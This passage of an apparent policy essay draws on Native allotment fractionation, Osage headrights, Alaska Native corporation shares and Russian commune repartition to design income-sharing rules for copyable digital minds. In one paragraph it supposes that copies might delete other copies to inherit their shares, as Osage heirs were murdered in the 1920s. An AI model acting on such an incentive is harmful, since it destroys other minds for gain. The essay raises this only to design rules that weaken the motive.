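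The owners also have to agree on what to do with the land. If a tract has twenty or more Native owners, the Interior Department can approve a lease or sale only if a majority consents. Finding and persuading hundreds of people often costs more than a lease would bring in, so good land can go unused. By 2018, according to Degenfelder and Broman, 243,000 people owned nearly 2.5 million interests in 100,000 fractionated tracts, which covered more than six million acres.

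Money is easier to divide than a farm. When the copying founder's clan shares 10 units among 91 members, a computer can make 91 payments of about 0.11 units at almost no cost. But the payments may be too small to use. If running an instance costs 1 unit, no member's share is enough to run it. The members could pool their shares to run ten instances, but they would have to agree on which ten.

### Forced return to the tribe

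Ending allotment in 1934 did not stop fractionation, because allotted land was still divided among heirs when its owners died. A 1928 report to Congress had already described the system as unworkable, and studies in 1960 found that half of the roughly 12 million acres of allotted trust land was in tracts with several owners. Congress did not act until 1983, when it passed the Indian Land Consolidation Act. Under section 207, when an owner died, their interest in a tract passed to the tribe if it made up 2% or less of the tract and had earned less than $100 in the previous year. The owner's family got no compensation for this transfer, known as escheat.

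*Hodel v. Irving* concerned four members of the Oglala Sioux Tribe who died within months of the law's passage, leaving 41 interests that fell under the new rule. The Bureau valued one person's 26 interests at about $2,700 in total, which the Court did not consider trivial. The Court also doubted that a single year's income was a good measure of value, since land with timber or minerals might earn nothing for years.

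Even so, the U.S. Supreme Court called fractionation a serious public problem and accepted that consolidated land would be more productive, so that many of the people who lost an interest would also gain as members of the tribe. But it would not accept a complete ban on passing the interests on. Under section 207, an owner could not leave an interest even to a relative who already owned part of the same tract, although this would have reduced the number of owners. The Court suggested that Congress could instead forbid owners to subdivide small interests further. Congress had by then amended section 207, but the Court struck down the amended version too, in *Babbitt v. Youpee* (1997).

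Both rulings rest on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without just compensation. A legislature setting up an income for digital minds could avoid this difficulty by providing from the start that very small shares lapse. If it instead granted shares as inheritable property and later tried to take the small ones back, it would be in much the same position as Congress.

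### A single heir

The American Indian Probate Reform Act of 2004 came closer to the Court's suggestion. If someone dies without a will, an interest of 5% or less now goes undivided to one heir, generally the oldest surviving child, or to the tribe if there is no eligible heir. The act also allows the other heirs, the co-owners or the tribe to buy such an interest at market value before it is passed on.

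In the example of the man with 160 acres, the sixteen grandchildren each have 6.25%, which is above the limit, so their interests still split. The 64 great-grandchildren each have about 1.6%, so their interests stay whole, and the tract keeps 64 owners instead of growing to 256 and then 1,024. This is an improvement, but the rule doesn't reduce the number of owners of a tract that already has 439, and an owner can avoid it by leaving a will. It also leaves most of the children with nothing. Identifying the oldest copy could again depend on an operator's records, whereas it is clear which person is the oldest.

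### Buying the interests back

The third remedy was to pay owners to give up their interests. In 1996 Elouise Cobell, a member of the Blackfeet Nation, sued the government over its handling of money it held for about 300,000 Native Americans. The settlement provided $1.9 billion to buy fractional interests from willing sellers at fair market value and transfer them to tribes. According to the Interior Department's *Land Buy-Back Program for Tribal Nations*, the program ran from December 2012 to November 24, 2022.

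The program paid $1.69 billion to more than 123,000 people and moved the equivalent of nearly three million acres into tribal ownership, according to the Interior Department's *Three Million Acres of Land Returned to Tribes* (2023). *Land consolidation back on the agenda for Indian Country* (2024) reports that the department spent only $149.8 million of the $285 million the settlement allowed for administration and used the savings to buy about 100,000 more land interests.

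Fractionation fell much less than these figures suggest. The program bought nearly 1.1 million interests, but the number available for purchase dropped only from 2.9 million to 2.4 million. Presumably inheritance was creating new interests while the department bought old ones. The department expects the total to pass its old level by 2038 without further purchases. In 2009 a senior official told the Senate that $2 billion could clear as much as 80% of the interests, and that solving the whole problem would take $6 billion to $8 billion. By 2016 the department's estimate for the remaining interests was more than $20 billion.

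Degenfelder and Broman conclude from this that money alone will not solve the problem. They also criticize the department for not using an older provision that would have let it recover the price of an interest from the land's later income and spend the money again. The number of interests bought understates what the program achieved, because a tribe that owns more than half of a tract can approve a lease without tracking down the other owners. The number of tracts with at least 50% tribal ownership more than doubled at the places where the program made offers, although only 1,916 tracts came entirely into tribal ownership.

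The Interior Department must settle the estate of everyone who dies owning trust land, however little it is worth. Its open cases rose from about 19,000 in 2013 to 55,000 in 2026, according to *Many American Indian and Alaska Native Families Wait Years*, a December 2026 article from GAO, Congress's auditing agency. A typical case now takes about five years. One parcel in South Dakota had nearly 1,150 owners in 2022. Kevin Washburn, a former head of Indian affairs at the department, told FedScoop that the government should not spend $75 a year to administer an account worth less than $1.

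Buying back shares from copied minds would be even less likely to work if the remaining holders could keep dividing theirs, because copying is much faster than raising children. The rule for passing on shares would have to change before the purchases began.

Before 1887 tribes did not have this problem, because no member owned a fraction of the land that could pass to heirs. Common ownership may also have been better economically. Degenfelder and Broman cite a 2020 study by Christian Dippel, Dustin Frye and Bryan Leonard, who found that allotments their owners could not freely transfer did worse than either ordinary private land or land that tribes held in common. A lineage could likewise keep its share in a common fund that only living members could draw on. No copy would then inherit a share too small to use, but whoever controlled the fund could decide which instances ran.

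## Osage headrights: mineral income tied to a 1906 roll

The Osage, whose reservation is in northeastern Oklahoma, kept their minerals in common when Congress divided their land. Members held shares of the mineral income and could leave them to heirs. Congress fixed the number of shares at the start, so anyone born later could get one only from an existing holder. This system has run for more than a century and is the closest working example of a lineage share.

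### One share for each name

The U.S. Congress passed the Osage Allotment Act on June 28, 1906. The act started from the tribe's roll as of January 1 that year and added children born before July 1, 1907, to people on it. The final roll had 2,229 names. Each person on it, including infants, received three 160-acre tracts and a share of the remaining land. The tribe kept the oil, gas and coal underneath, which its council could lease with the Interior Secretary's approval. The government collected the royalties, withheld limited sums for schools and administration, and paid out the rest every quarter in equal shares.

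A headright is the right to one of those shares. According to the Osage Nation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, no individual owns the minerals, which the United States holds in trust for the tribe. The tribe can therefore lease them without the consent of everyone who shares the income, which avoids the deadlock over allotted land. But headright holders depend on the government to manage the money properly. In 2011 the tribe won $380 million from the government over lost headright income, according to Clary, writing for the news outlet ICT and the *Tulsa World*.

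Congress meant the trust to last 25 years, after which whoever owned the surface would also own the minerals. It extended the trust several times and made it permanent in 1978.

Because the roll stayed open for a year after the act passed, a family could gain another share of land and income by having a baby before it closed. Mark Freeman, an 83-year-old member of the tribal council, testified at the hearing *H.R. 2912, to Reaffirm the Inherent Sovereign Rights of the Osage Tribe* that some women had labor induced to beat the deadline (House Committee on Resources, 2004). Pregnancy limited how much any family could gain this way. A digital mind with a year's notice could make thousands of copies, so the government would have to set a closing date for a roll of founders that was earlier than the announcement.

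The act also let the tribe challenge names that it believed had got onto the roll by fraud. The principal chief had three months to submit a list of these names. The tribe had to prove each case, and the Interior Secretary's decision was final.

### Two generations of one headright

When owners die without wills, a headright splits among heirs much as an allotment does. Suppose a widow on the roll has four children, all born after it closed, and each of them has four children. Leaving spouses aside, each grandchild inherits a sixteenth of her headright. If her neighbor has one child and one grandchild, that grandchild inherits a whole headright, sixteen times as much as each of the widow's grandchildren.

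Many families departed from this pattern. If someone died with no spouse or descendants, the act divided the headright equally between the parents, so a couple on the roll who lost an unmarried, childless son or daughter would each have one and a half headrights. In 1912 Congress let adults on the roll leave their headrights by will, with the Interior Secretary's approval. Freeman pointed out that a parent of twelve children could leave everything to one favorite.

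In *In the Matter of the Estate of Little Bear* (1995), the Supreme Court of Oklahoma traced the headrights of Hayes Little Bear, who was on the original roll. He had 2⅔ headrights when he died in 1946. The last column of the table shows where each went.

| Recipient | Headrights received | Part of each original headright |
|---|---|---|
| *From Hayes, who died in 1946* | | |
| Mae, his widow | 1⅔ | 5/8 |
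| Two daughters | 1/2 each | 3/16 each |
| Harold, his son | none | none |
| *From Mae, who died in 1988* | | |
| Recipients during her lifetime | 5/12 in total | 5/32 in total |
| Her two nephews | 5/8 each | 15/64 each |

Mae was white, and she and Hayes had no children together. Hayes's daughters challenged Mae's will, arguing that federal law entitled them to buy the nephews' share at market value. The court ruled for the nephews, so almost half of what Hayes had owned went to two men who were neither Osage nor related to him by blood. Harold's own two daughters received nothing under either will.

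If Congress had instead divided the income equally among all living descendants, each of the perhaps 20,000 alive in 2004 would have had about a ninth of a headright. The rule limited the total number of headrights but did little to keep the shares equal, since some Osages have several and many have none.

### How outsiders came to own a quarter

About 25% of headrights, or roughly 557, now belong to people and organizations that are not Osage. The Bureau of Indian Affairs named some of them in *Non-Osage Headright Holders* (2022). The University of Texas has 2.75 headrights, Stanford University has one, and an animal shelter in Tulsa has 0.64359. The named holders together have about 39, so most of the 557 must belong to holders the Bureau did not name, including hundreds of private individuals.

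The smallest holding on the list is the Orange County Rehabilitation Institute's 0.00085 of a headright. The Oklahoma Historical Society holds 2.31666 headrights as trustee for the estate of Lillie Burkhart, an Osage woman. Public Radio Tulsa (2023) reported that her bequest had paid more than $1 million since 1984, adjusted for inflation. If that total covers the whole holding, each headright has paid an average of roughly $11,000 a year, and the Institute's share less than $10 a year.

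Headrights left the tribe easily because the law restricted Osage owners much more than other owners. An Osage could not sell a headright or give it away while alive, and creditors could not seize it. But an Osage could leave it to an outsider, who from 1924 could sell it with the Interior Secretary's approval or lose it in bankruptcy. It could then pass from one outsider to another indefinitely.

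Congress gradually restricted who could inherit headrights. A 1925 law allowed only people of Indian blood, apart from existing spouses, to inherit from Osages who had at least half Indian ancestry, but courts held that the law did not apply to wills. Rarick (1978), in *Lands Allotted Among the Osage Indians*, repeats an account that some families met the ancestry requirement by using Indians from Mexico. In 1950 Congress began requiring heirs to be U.S. citizens who were on a federal Indian roll or descended from someone who was.

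Since 1978, an outsider who inherits a headright from an Osage has generally received only a life estate, meaning the income until death. The headright then goes to an Osage heir or to the tribe. The 1978 rule did not affect headrights that outsiders already owned outright, so Mae could leave hers to her nephews ten years later.

### The killings of the 1920s

Osages could not sell their headrights, so outsiders usually got them by inheritance. Clary reports that white families commonly married into Osage families between 1921 and 1926, some hoping to inherit headrights. Murder often sped up the inheritance, as the journalist David Grann describes in *Killers of the Flower Moon*. Mollie Burkhart, an Osage woman with a white husband, saw members of her family murdered one after another. Freeman testified that smaller groups of relatives in other families had died in the same way.

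In 1925 Congress barred anyone convicted of killing an Osage, or of arranging the killing, from inheriting any of the victim's estate. A killer who was never convicted could still inherit. Congress also helped pay for prosecuting the murders in 1926 and 1928.

Copies that stood to inherit from their founder would have the same motive, and deleting a program might leave less evidence than killing a person. Spreading a dead member's income over the whole lineage would weaken that motive. In the clan of 91 that shares 10 units, a copy that inherited another's entire share would double its income from about 0.11 to 0.22. If all the survivors split that share, each would gain only about 0.001. Some motive would remain, because a copy that deleted all the others would receive the full 10 units.

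### Votes in sixty-fourths

The 1906 act also set up a tribal government with a principal chief, an assistant chief and a council of eight. At first everyone on the roll had a headright, so nobody needed to ask whether membership depended on having one. Federal courts and the Bureau of Indian Affairs later decided that it did, and Osages without headrights could not vote or run for office.

Votes were also proportional to headrights. Freeman told the committee that someone with half a headright had half a vote, and someone with 1/64 had 1/64 of a vote. Outsiders and people under 18 could not vote, and nobody could vote on their behalf. In the Little Bear family, this rule would have turned Hayes's 2⅔ votes into half a vote for each daughter. Mae's 1⅔ votes would have been lost because she was not Osage.

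Freeman first voted at 73, after his mother died and left him her headright. Before that, he drove her and his wife to the polls, where officials would not let him into the room. One woman wrote to the committee that she had never thought it right to have to lose a loved one to take part in tribal government. She knew two brothers who could never vote because their father had left them land instead of headrights.

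Freeman's testimony broadly supports the estimate that about 4,000 of 16,000 descendants could vote by 2004. He said that a little over 4,000 people owned headrights or parts of them, and that almost 16,000 had federal certificates of Osage blood. He did not say whether the 4,000 included children or outsiders, who could not vote, and he thought there might be 20,000 descendants. Both uncertainties suggest that a quarter or less of descendants could vote. He also reported a little over 3,000 votes in the last election, presumably meaning voters, since there were only 2,229 headrights to vote with.

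Exclusion also had effects outside elections. Jessica Moore, a student who was three-eighths Osage, testified that she could not apply for scholarships reserved for tribal members or for a permit to use eagle feathers in traditional dances. The Senate Committee on Indian Affairs (2004) noted in *To Reaffirm the Inherent Sovereign Rights of the Osage Tribe* that even some full-blooded Osages did not legally count as Indians.

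### Equal votes and unequal income

Reformers had been trying to widen the vote for decades. In the early 1970s, three young Osages without headrights persuaded a senator to introduce a bill. It failed because many headright holders feared that Osages without headrights, who were the majority, would vote to redistribute the mineral income. In 1994, after a court victory, reformers held an election open to every adult Osage, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that only Congress could change the tribe's form of government.

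The 2004 bill succeeded partly because it addressed that fear. Robert Yarbrough, chairman of the Osage Shareholders Association, told the House committee that headright holders would support equal voting as long as the law protected their shares. *Public Law 108–431*, which took effect that December, provided that the 1906 roll determined who had received land and mineral shares but did not define tribal membership for all purposes. The Osage could choose their own members and form of government, provided that they did not reduce anyone's mineral share.

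The Osage Nation ratified a new constitution in March 2006. It opens membership to every lineal descendant of the people on the 1906 roll and gives each citizen an equal vote. It forbids the tribe's government from making mineral royalty laws that conflict with federal law. Headright holders separately elect a Minerals Council to handle mineral leases.

Both electorates voted in June 2026. Citizens chose a new principal chief, as Pablo (2026) reports in *Just months after electing a new chief, many Osage Nation citizens want him out*. In the Minerals Council election, a recount overturned the declared wins of two candidates, according to Pablo's *Osage Minerals Council recount results in incumbents' ouster*.

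The separation is incomplete. An opinion piece in Osage News objected that the constitution gives the principal chief a say over mineral leases, although people without headrights can vote for the chief and hold the office. Still, the Osage have shown that a government can give people equal votes without giving them equal incomes.

Digital minds could not simply adopt the same combination, because equal votes would still reward copying. The old Osage system of fractional votes would have held the copying clan to one vote in ten, but it kept living people out of politics until a relative died. A rule for copies could avoid that by dividing a lineage's vote among its living members instead of letting them inherit parts of it.

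Headright holders could also rely on federal law to protect their income from the new majority, whereas humans outvoted by digital minds in a sovereign country would have no such protection.

### Bringing headrights back

Some outsiders want to return their headrights, but the law makes this difficult. Under a 1984 act, an outsider who wants to sell must first offer the headright to certain Osage heirs of its original owner, then to any other Osage, and finally to the tribe. The Interior Secretary must also approve the sale. The Osage Minerals Council (2021) explained that the act prevents gifts because it requires a sale. It added that no outsider had used the act's procedure in over two decades. Yet an outsider can leave a headright to anyone by will.

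One exception came up at the 2004 hearing. An owner had arranged in their will for an auction of two and a half headrights at which only Osages could bid, and Osages bought them all.

In November 2021 the Minerals Council voted unanimously to ask Congress to allow gifts and sales of headrights to the council, the tribe or individual Osages. After the film of *Killers of the Flower Moon* came out in 2023, outsiders began coming to council meetings to ask how to return their headrights. The Oklahoma Historical Society also wants to hand over the ones it manages.

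Herrera reported for Osage News in late 2024 that lawyers for the tribe and the council were working on a new draft, after an earlier one-page version, for Representative Frank Lucas, who had also sponsored the 2004 act. They still had to decide what should happen when an original owner has no living descendants, and whether other Osages could buy the returned headrights. In the meantime, Geoffrey Standing Bear, then principal chief, suggested that outsiders donate their headright income to the tribe or to the Osage Foundation.

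Even if Congress passes such a law, it will return only the headrights that owners choose to give or sell. Taking the rest would probably require compensation, because headrights are property. Preventing headrights from leaving Osage ownership would have been far cheaper. If the 1978 rule had applied from the start, Mae Little Bear would have received the income from her 1⅔ headrights for life, and her nephews would have inherited none of them.

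## Alaska Native corporation shares and people born after 1971

Osages born after their roll closed could get a headright only from someone who already had one. In 1971 Congress put Alaska Natives born after that year in much the same position with Native corporation shares. Congress later let existing shareholders vote to issue new shares to the people it had left out, so the people who decide are the ones who would have to share.

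### One hundred shares each

In the late 1960s, oil companies found oil on Alaska's North Slope and planned a pipeline across land that Native people claimed. The *Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act*, which became law on December 18, 1971, extinguished those claims. In exchange, as Blair (2016), in *Issuing New Stock in ANCSA Corporations*, explains, Native people got $962.5 million and title to 44 million acres. The money and land went to new companies, twelve regional corporations and more than 200 village corporations, with Native people as their shareholders. (A thirteenth regional corporation, for Natives living outside Alaska, got money but no land, and the state dissolved it in 2013.)

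Each person who enrolled got 100 shares in a regional corporation, and village residents got another 100 in a village corporation. Applicants had to be U.S. citizens, alive on the day the act became law, and at least one-quarter Native by ancestry. Someone without proof of ancestry could still qualify if a village regarded them and a parent as Native. White's *A Tradition of Belonging* reports that about 74,000 people had enrolled by 1973.

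Shareholders can't sell these shares, but they can leave them by will or give them to close relatives. An heir who is neither a Native nor a Native's descendant receives dividends but cannot vote. Voting rights return if the shares later pass to someone who qualifies.

Alaska Natives born after 1971 had to wait to receive corporation shares as a gift or an inheritance. Gerad Godfrey, whose family belongs to Afognak Native Corporation, was born in 1972. He told the Anchorage Daily News (2021) that he had watched three older siblings collect thousands of dollars in dividends. When his father asked him to help stuff envelopes for a campaign to join a Native corporation's board, he refused, saying it wasn't his corporation.

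Gifts and inheritance have spread the shares among more people. Bristol Bay Native Corporation, in southwestern Alaska, began with about 5,500 shareholders and now has about 12,000, according to KDLG's *Bristol Bay Native Corporation opens enrollment to descendants* (2025). The number of original shares is still roughly 550,000, so the average holding has fallen from 100 to about 46.

### What the 1987 amendments allowed

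The original act banned the sale of shares for only twenty years. As 1991 approached, Native leaders asked Congress to keep the ban and to let their children become shareholders. Congress did both in the *Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act Amendments of 1987*, which became law on February 3, 1988. The ban now lasts until a corporation's shareholders vote to end it, and none had done so by 2016.

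A corporation could also issue new shares, with or without charge, to Natives born after December 18, 1971, to Natives aged 65 or over, and to people who had qualified in 1971 but missed enrollment. People could easily miss it. Blair reports that in 1970, 141 of Alaska's 287 village communities had no satisfactory telecommunications, many Native people spoke little or no English, and some were serving in the Vietnam War.

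No one could receive more than 100 of these new shares. A corporation could make them life shares, which end when the holder dies, with nothing paid to the estate. In 1992 Congress allowed corporations to issue the new shares to descendants with less than one-quarter Native ancestry as well. Adopted children count as descendants if they were adopted before turning 18, so nobody can enlarge a family's claim by adopting adults.

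The shareholders had to approve any new issue of shares. Under the 1988 law this took a majority of all the votes in the corporation, so not voting had the same effect as voting no. The U.S. Code's *Title 43* now requires only a majority of the shares present or represented by proxy at the meeting, unless the corporation sets a higher threshold. If a board won't act, holders of a quarter of the votes can force it to put the issue to a shareholder vote.

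The Reagan administration nearly vetoed the bill, although the House had passed it by 397 votes to 9. In *Enrolled Bill H.R. 278*, a memo from the White House counsel's office, Bryan (1988) objected that giving away new shares would dilute the old ones. Shareholders who had voted against issuing the new shares might then be able to claim compensation for a taking of their property. The government's lawyers thought this was a close question, partly because of *Hodel v. Irving*, which the Supreme Court had decided the year before.

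Life shares are easier to defend legally than the rule the Court struck down in that case, because holders know from the start that their shares will lapse.

### Large and small families

Suppose a corporation has two original shareholders, Anna and Ben, with 100 shares each, and pays out a fixed total of $24,000 a year. Anna has four children, and each of those children has four children. Ben has one child and one grandchild. This example ignores spouses and gifts.

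While Anna and Ben are alive, they receive $12,000 each and their children get nothing. If the corporation then issues 100 shares to each of the five children, there are 700 shares, and each of the seven people gets about $3,429. Anna and Ben lose the same amount individually, but the total for Anna's family rises from $12,000 to about $17,100, while the total for Ben's falls to about $6,900.

The next table shows the shareholdings two generations later, when only the seventeen grandchildren are alive. In the last two columns, every child and grandchild received 100 new shares on reaching adulthood.

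| | Inheritance alone | New heritable shares | New life shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in existence | 200 | 2,400 | 1,900 |
| Each of Anna's 16 grandchildren | $750 | about $1,310 | about $1,340 |
| Ben's grandchild | $12,000 | $3,000 | about $2,530 |

Inheritance alone produces the same sixteenfold gap between grandchildren as it did with headrights. New shares of either kind remove most of that gap. Life shares remove slightly more of it because they end when the children die. If the new shares are heritable instead, Ben's grandchild inherits 100 of them from a parent, while each of Anna's inherits only 25. The remaining inequality under life shares comes from the original 200 shares, which are still heritable. If those lapsed too, everyone would get about $1,410.

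Life shares have a bigger advantage when a population stops growing. If every shareholder had one child, issuing heritable shares would add another 200 shares each generation without limit. With life shares, the total would settle at 400 once the older generation had died.

Corporations usually forbid gifts of life shares because, as Blair explains, they would have to keep track of the giver, who might no longer be a shareholder. If a woman gave her life shares to her son, he would hold them until she died. If he died first, his heirs would hold them for the rest of her life.

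Both kinds of new issue come close to a per-head rule, so they would reward copying in much the same way. Life shares would also lose most of their advantage, because a copy could keep its share for as long as somebody kept it running. The shares might instead have to expire on a fixed date or be subject to periodic recounts like those some villages have used for land.

The settlement requires each regional corporation to share 70% of its revenue from timber and underground resources among all twelve, in proportion to their original enrollments. Under the 1987 amendments, issuing new shares does not change this division. In *Shareholder Resolution* (2025), Bering Straits Native Corporation, in northwestern Alaska, says it expects its number of shareholders to triple from 8,300 within five years of opening its roll. Its percentage of the common revenue will stay the same. Similarly, each lineage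 of copied minds could receive a fixed amount while keeping its roll open to new copies.

### Who has opened the roll

In December 2021, the Anchorage Daily News reported that only about a dozen of the roughly 200 corporations had issued shares to people born after 1971. Six of these were regional corporations: Arctic Slope, NANA and Doyon, which had changed their articles of incorporation by 1992, followed by Sealaska in 2007, Ahtna in 2008 and Calista in 2015. Choggiung, a village corporation in the Bristol Bay region, voted to admit descendants in 2022. Shareholders of three more regional corporations, Bristol Bay, Bering Straits and Chugach Alaska, voted to do the same in October 2025, bringing the regional total to nine of twelve. About sixteen corporations have now agreed to admit descendants, fewer than one in ten.

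In June 2007, a solid majority of shareholders in Sealaska, the regional corporation for southeastern Alaska, voted to admit Natives born after 1971, which could have added some 5,000 shareholders, according to *Sealaska ownership extended to descendants of original shareholders* (Schoenfeld, 2007). They still had to prove one-quarter Native ancestry. On June 25, 2022, shareholders dropped that requirement by 750,283 votes to 497,946, which Sealaska put at 57% in favor and 40% against. This made up to 17,000 more descendants eligible. The first to enroll was Angela Michaud, a board member who had owned one share, a gift from her grandmother. KTOO (2022) reported that she received 100 more to hold for life.

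The second vote left out people born before the 1971 cutoff who have less than one-quarter Native ancestry, for whom Congress has never authorized new shares. Someone born in 1970 may therefore have to wait to inherit shares, while a younger sibling with the same ancestors can enroll.

Bristol Bay's vote on October 4, 2025 was much more lopsided, with about 86% in favor. Turnout was around 60%, so the yes votes were roughly 52% of all the votes in the corporation, which would only just have passed under the 1988 rule. Sealaska's vote, with 57% in favor, would have needed a turnout of about 88% to pass under that rule.

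### How Bristol Bay limited the dilution

Bristol Bay offered descendants 20 life shares each instead of 100. It expects up to 12,000 people to qualify. According to its *Highlights 2025 BBNC Annual Meeting of Shareholders* (2025), it had paid shareholders about $31 million in the previous year. The table shows how a fixed $31 million would be divided if everyone eligible enrolled and every share had the same dividend and one vote.

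| New issue | Income from 100 original shares | Income from one descendant's new shares | New shares' part of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about $5,640 | none | none |
| 20 shares each | about $3,920 | about $785 | 30% |
| 100 shares each | about $1,770 | about $1,770 | 69% |

The smaller share issue leaves most of the votes with the original shares but still cuts the income from them by 30%. Bristol Bay says it wants existing shareholders' dividends to keep rising. On these assumptions, it would have to increase the total payout by about 44%, to $44.5 million, just to keep those dividends level.

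Many voters stood to gain anyway. Bristol Bay's president, Jason Metrokin, told White that about two-thirds of the eligible descendants already held original shares through gifts or inheritance. These descendants lose income on their old shares but get 20 new ones each. With a fixed payout, they gain overall if they hold fewer than about 46 original shares, which is also the average holding. People who still have most of their original hundred shares clearly lose, as do shareholders born too early to qualify for new ones.

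Other corporations have softened the loss differently. Sealaska gave elders 100 extra non-voting shares to make up for the dilution of their original stock. Doyon issues 30 shares to a child and 70 more at age 18. Kuukpik, a North Slope village corporation, initially gave descendants 50 shares and adds five a year for ten years. Issuing shares in stages only postpones the dilution, whereas the elder shares compensate elders for it but reduce everyone else's dividends.

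### Property against birth date

Existing shareholders can argue that the act settled a legal claim, and that the people alive in 1971 were the ones who settled it. Some also gave up money to build their corporations. Afognak's early shareholders left their timber earnings in the business, while cousins in a nearby village spent theirs on boats and outboard motors. Afognak later built a large government contracting business, and by 2021 a person with 100 shares received about $20,000 a year. Godfrey, who eventually inherited some of his grandmother's shares, opposes issuing new shares, mainly because that would dilute existing ones. He also thinks going without shares as a boy made him value them more.

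Elders in villages with few paid jobs may have trouble paying for fuel or food if their dividends shrink. Issuing enough new shares could also leave the original shareholders with a minority of the votes, and well-paid directors could lose their seats.

People left off the roll can reply that the act extinguished their claims along with their elders'. Native groups had held the land for thousands of years, and nobody born in 1972 agreed to give it up. Land can matter more to them than dividends. In 2021, Justin Mitchak Gatten, a 37-year-old Iñupiat father of four in Utqiagvik, was renting an old Quonset hut. The local village corporation owned land nearby but offered building lots only to original shareholders. Gatten did not qualify because he had only ten shares, all inherited from his mother.

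Supporters also point out that the corporations will need younger leaders. People can take part with very few shares. Hallie Bissett won a seat on the board of Cook Inlet Region, Inc. with three inherited shares, which sometimes paid her only $20 a quarter.

The argument from sacrifice justifies paying early shareholders back, as Sealaska's elder shares partly do. It is a much weaker reason to shut out later generations permanently, because it doesn't apply to people who only inherited their shares. These heirs gave up no early dividends, and in most cases their only advantage over a cousin without shares is that somebody chose to leave them some.

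### Why consent took so long

Bristol Bay Native Corporation could have held a vote on opening enrollment in 1988, but waited 37 years. Support among surveyed shareholders rose from 27% in 1984, the year of the first survey, to 47% in 1994, 69% in 2014 and 72% in 2024, though half of those surveyed in 2014 would agree only if their benefits were safe (Bristol Bay Native Corporation, 2024). By 2024, about 60% of shareholders had inherited their shares or received them as gifts. The corporation suggests that this helps explain the growing support, since these shareholders may have relatives who received no shares.

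Members voting only out of self-interest would often vote no. If every newcomer gets as much as an existing member, a family gains only when it has more newcomers than the average family. The average here is two and a half children, so Anna's family would gain with four and Ben's would lose with one. A few very large families can raise the average so far that most families are below it and would lose if the roll were opened.

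A corporation that wants to issue new shares may face opposition, and it must pay for surveys, lawyers and actuaries, which small village corporations may be unable to afford. The process can also take years. Kuukpik debated its issue of new shares for six. In Utqiagvik, shareholders backed a proposal for new shares in 2017, but the board had not issued any by late 2021.

Suppose the ten founding minds have a closed roll that only a majority of them can open. If one founder asked to enroll its ninety copies, the other nine would vote no, so requiring consent would protect their shares from dilution by copying. But admitting an honest newcomer, unrelated to any founder, would also reduce each founder's share by about 0.9 units, so the founders would have a reason to refuse the newcomer too.

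In Alaska, resistance to issuing more shares weakened as the original shareholders died or gave shares away, and many of the new holders stood to gain from a further issue. Founding minds that can run indefinitely might never hand over their shares, so a vote against admitting newcomers might never change. It would be safer to include terms for admitting unrelated newcomers when the roll is first drawn up, before anyone has a share to lose.

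## Land divided by household size in Russia and China

A sharing rule can provide for newcomers from the start by having officials periodically recount the population and divide everything again. Many Russian peasant communes did this with their farmland before the 1917 revolution, and many Chinese villages did it after collective farming ended around 1980. China's government has since pressed villages to keep each household's land the same when its size changes.

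### Repartition in Russian communes

When Russia abolished serfdom in 1861, the law gave farmland to village communes, which divided it among households in scattered strips. Williams (2006), in *The Property Rights to Be Reformed*, distinguishes hereditary communes, where families passed their strips to their heirs, from repartitional communes, where the assembly could take back the strips and redistribute them if two thirds of the eligible voters agreed. This repartition did not affect a family's house or the land immediately around it.

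About 77% of peasant households belonged to repartitional communes. The figure was 100% in Moscow province but zero in Kovno and Vilno, in the Lithuanian part of the empire. Williams explains this pattern mainly by the soul tax, which the government began collecting on male peasants in 1724. Each commune or landlord decided how to divide the tax, and giving families land to match their working capacity helped all of them pay. Regions where the tax arrived late, including Lithuania, hardly adopted repartition. The explanation is plausible, though few records survive of what communes did before the tax.

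While the tax lasted, a growing family could expect more land but also a bigger tax bill. A lineage would likewise have less reason to make copies if each additional share came with a tax.

Many communes that had the right to repartition land did not use it. In Simbirsk, a province on the Volga, 98.5% of households held land in repartitional communes. But *Traditional Institutions and the Limits to Land Titling Reforms in Russia* (Vasilenok 2025), which uses a local farm census of 1910–11 to study 2,521 communes there, finds that about a third had never carried out a repartition. Williams cites evidence that about 60% of communes nationwide had not repartitioned between the end of serfdom and 1910, but also a survey of 400 communes in the central farming and middle Volga provinces, where more than 90% had done so since 1895. *Communal property rights and land redistributions in Late Tsarist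 Russia* (Nafziger 2015) concludes that repartitions were fairly rare and that communes usually kept their cost low.

### What each unit rewarded

Each commune chose what to count when dividing its land. Suppose a commune has 60 acres and two households of five people each. Ivan lives with his wife and three young daughters. Pyotr lives with his wife, their adult son, the son's wife and a baby grandson. In the tax census of 1857–59, the last before emancipation, Ivan's family had three males and Pyotr's had one.

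| Unit counted | Ivan's acres | Pyotr's acres | What the rule rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Males registered in 1857–59 | 45 | 15 | Nothing a family can still change |
| Males now in the household | 15 | 45 | Having sons and keeping them at home |
| Working couples | 20 | 40 | Marrying early |
| Mouths to feed | 30 | 30 | Any birth, or taking in any relative |

About 40% of the communes in Simbirsk counted resident males, and about 25% counted males on an old register, known as revision souls. Fewer than 1% counted both sexes, although the law allowed it. In the communes that used revision souls, a repartition could give a family different strips, but the family's total still depended on a count made half a century earlier, so later births did not increase it.

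Elsewhere, some communes counted each boy as a fraction of a man, and others gave land to each *tyaglo*, a husband and wife who worked as a team. Under the second rule, one more marriage in Pyotr's household would raise its land from 40 acres to 45 and cut Ivan's from 20 to 15. Williams reports that where land depended on marriage, families sometimes arranged marriages between children.

Counting couples or males directed land to people who could farm it, which mattered because peasants could not easily hire labor. But Ivan's daughters brought his household no land, even though they ate as much as Pyotr's grandson.

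Counting residents also gave household heads a reason to stop relatives from leaving. A son who moved to a city reduced the family's claim at the next repartition. Junior members needed a passport to leave the area, and the authorities would withhold it at the head's request. A family also needed the commune's agreement to divide into two households. Williams points out that keeping the son at home would not normally give each worker more land, but it did leave the head in charge of a larger household.

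### The Stolypin reforms

In November 1906 the government of Pyotr Stolypin, Russia's prime minister, gave householders the right to turn their communal strips into personal property, which later repartitions could not reduce. Owners could also ask to exchange scattered strips for a single block of land.

A family that had shrunk since the last repartition had the most to gain from a title, which would protect land it otherwise stood to lose. The decree partly offset this advantage. If the commune had carried out a general repartition in the previous 24 years, the family had to pay for any land beyond what its current size justified.

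Only about a fifth of peasant households had titled their land by 1917, though some historians had put the figure as high as two thirds. Dorothy Atkinson re-examined those numbers in *Statistics on the Russian Land Commune, 1905-1917*. She noted that communal landholding was strong after the revolution, which would be surprising if most peasants had already abandoned it.

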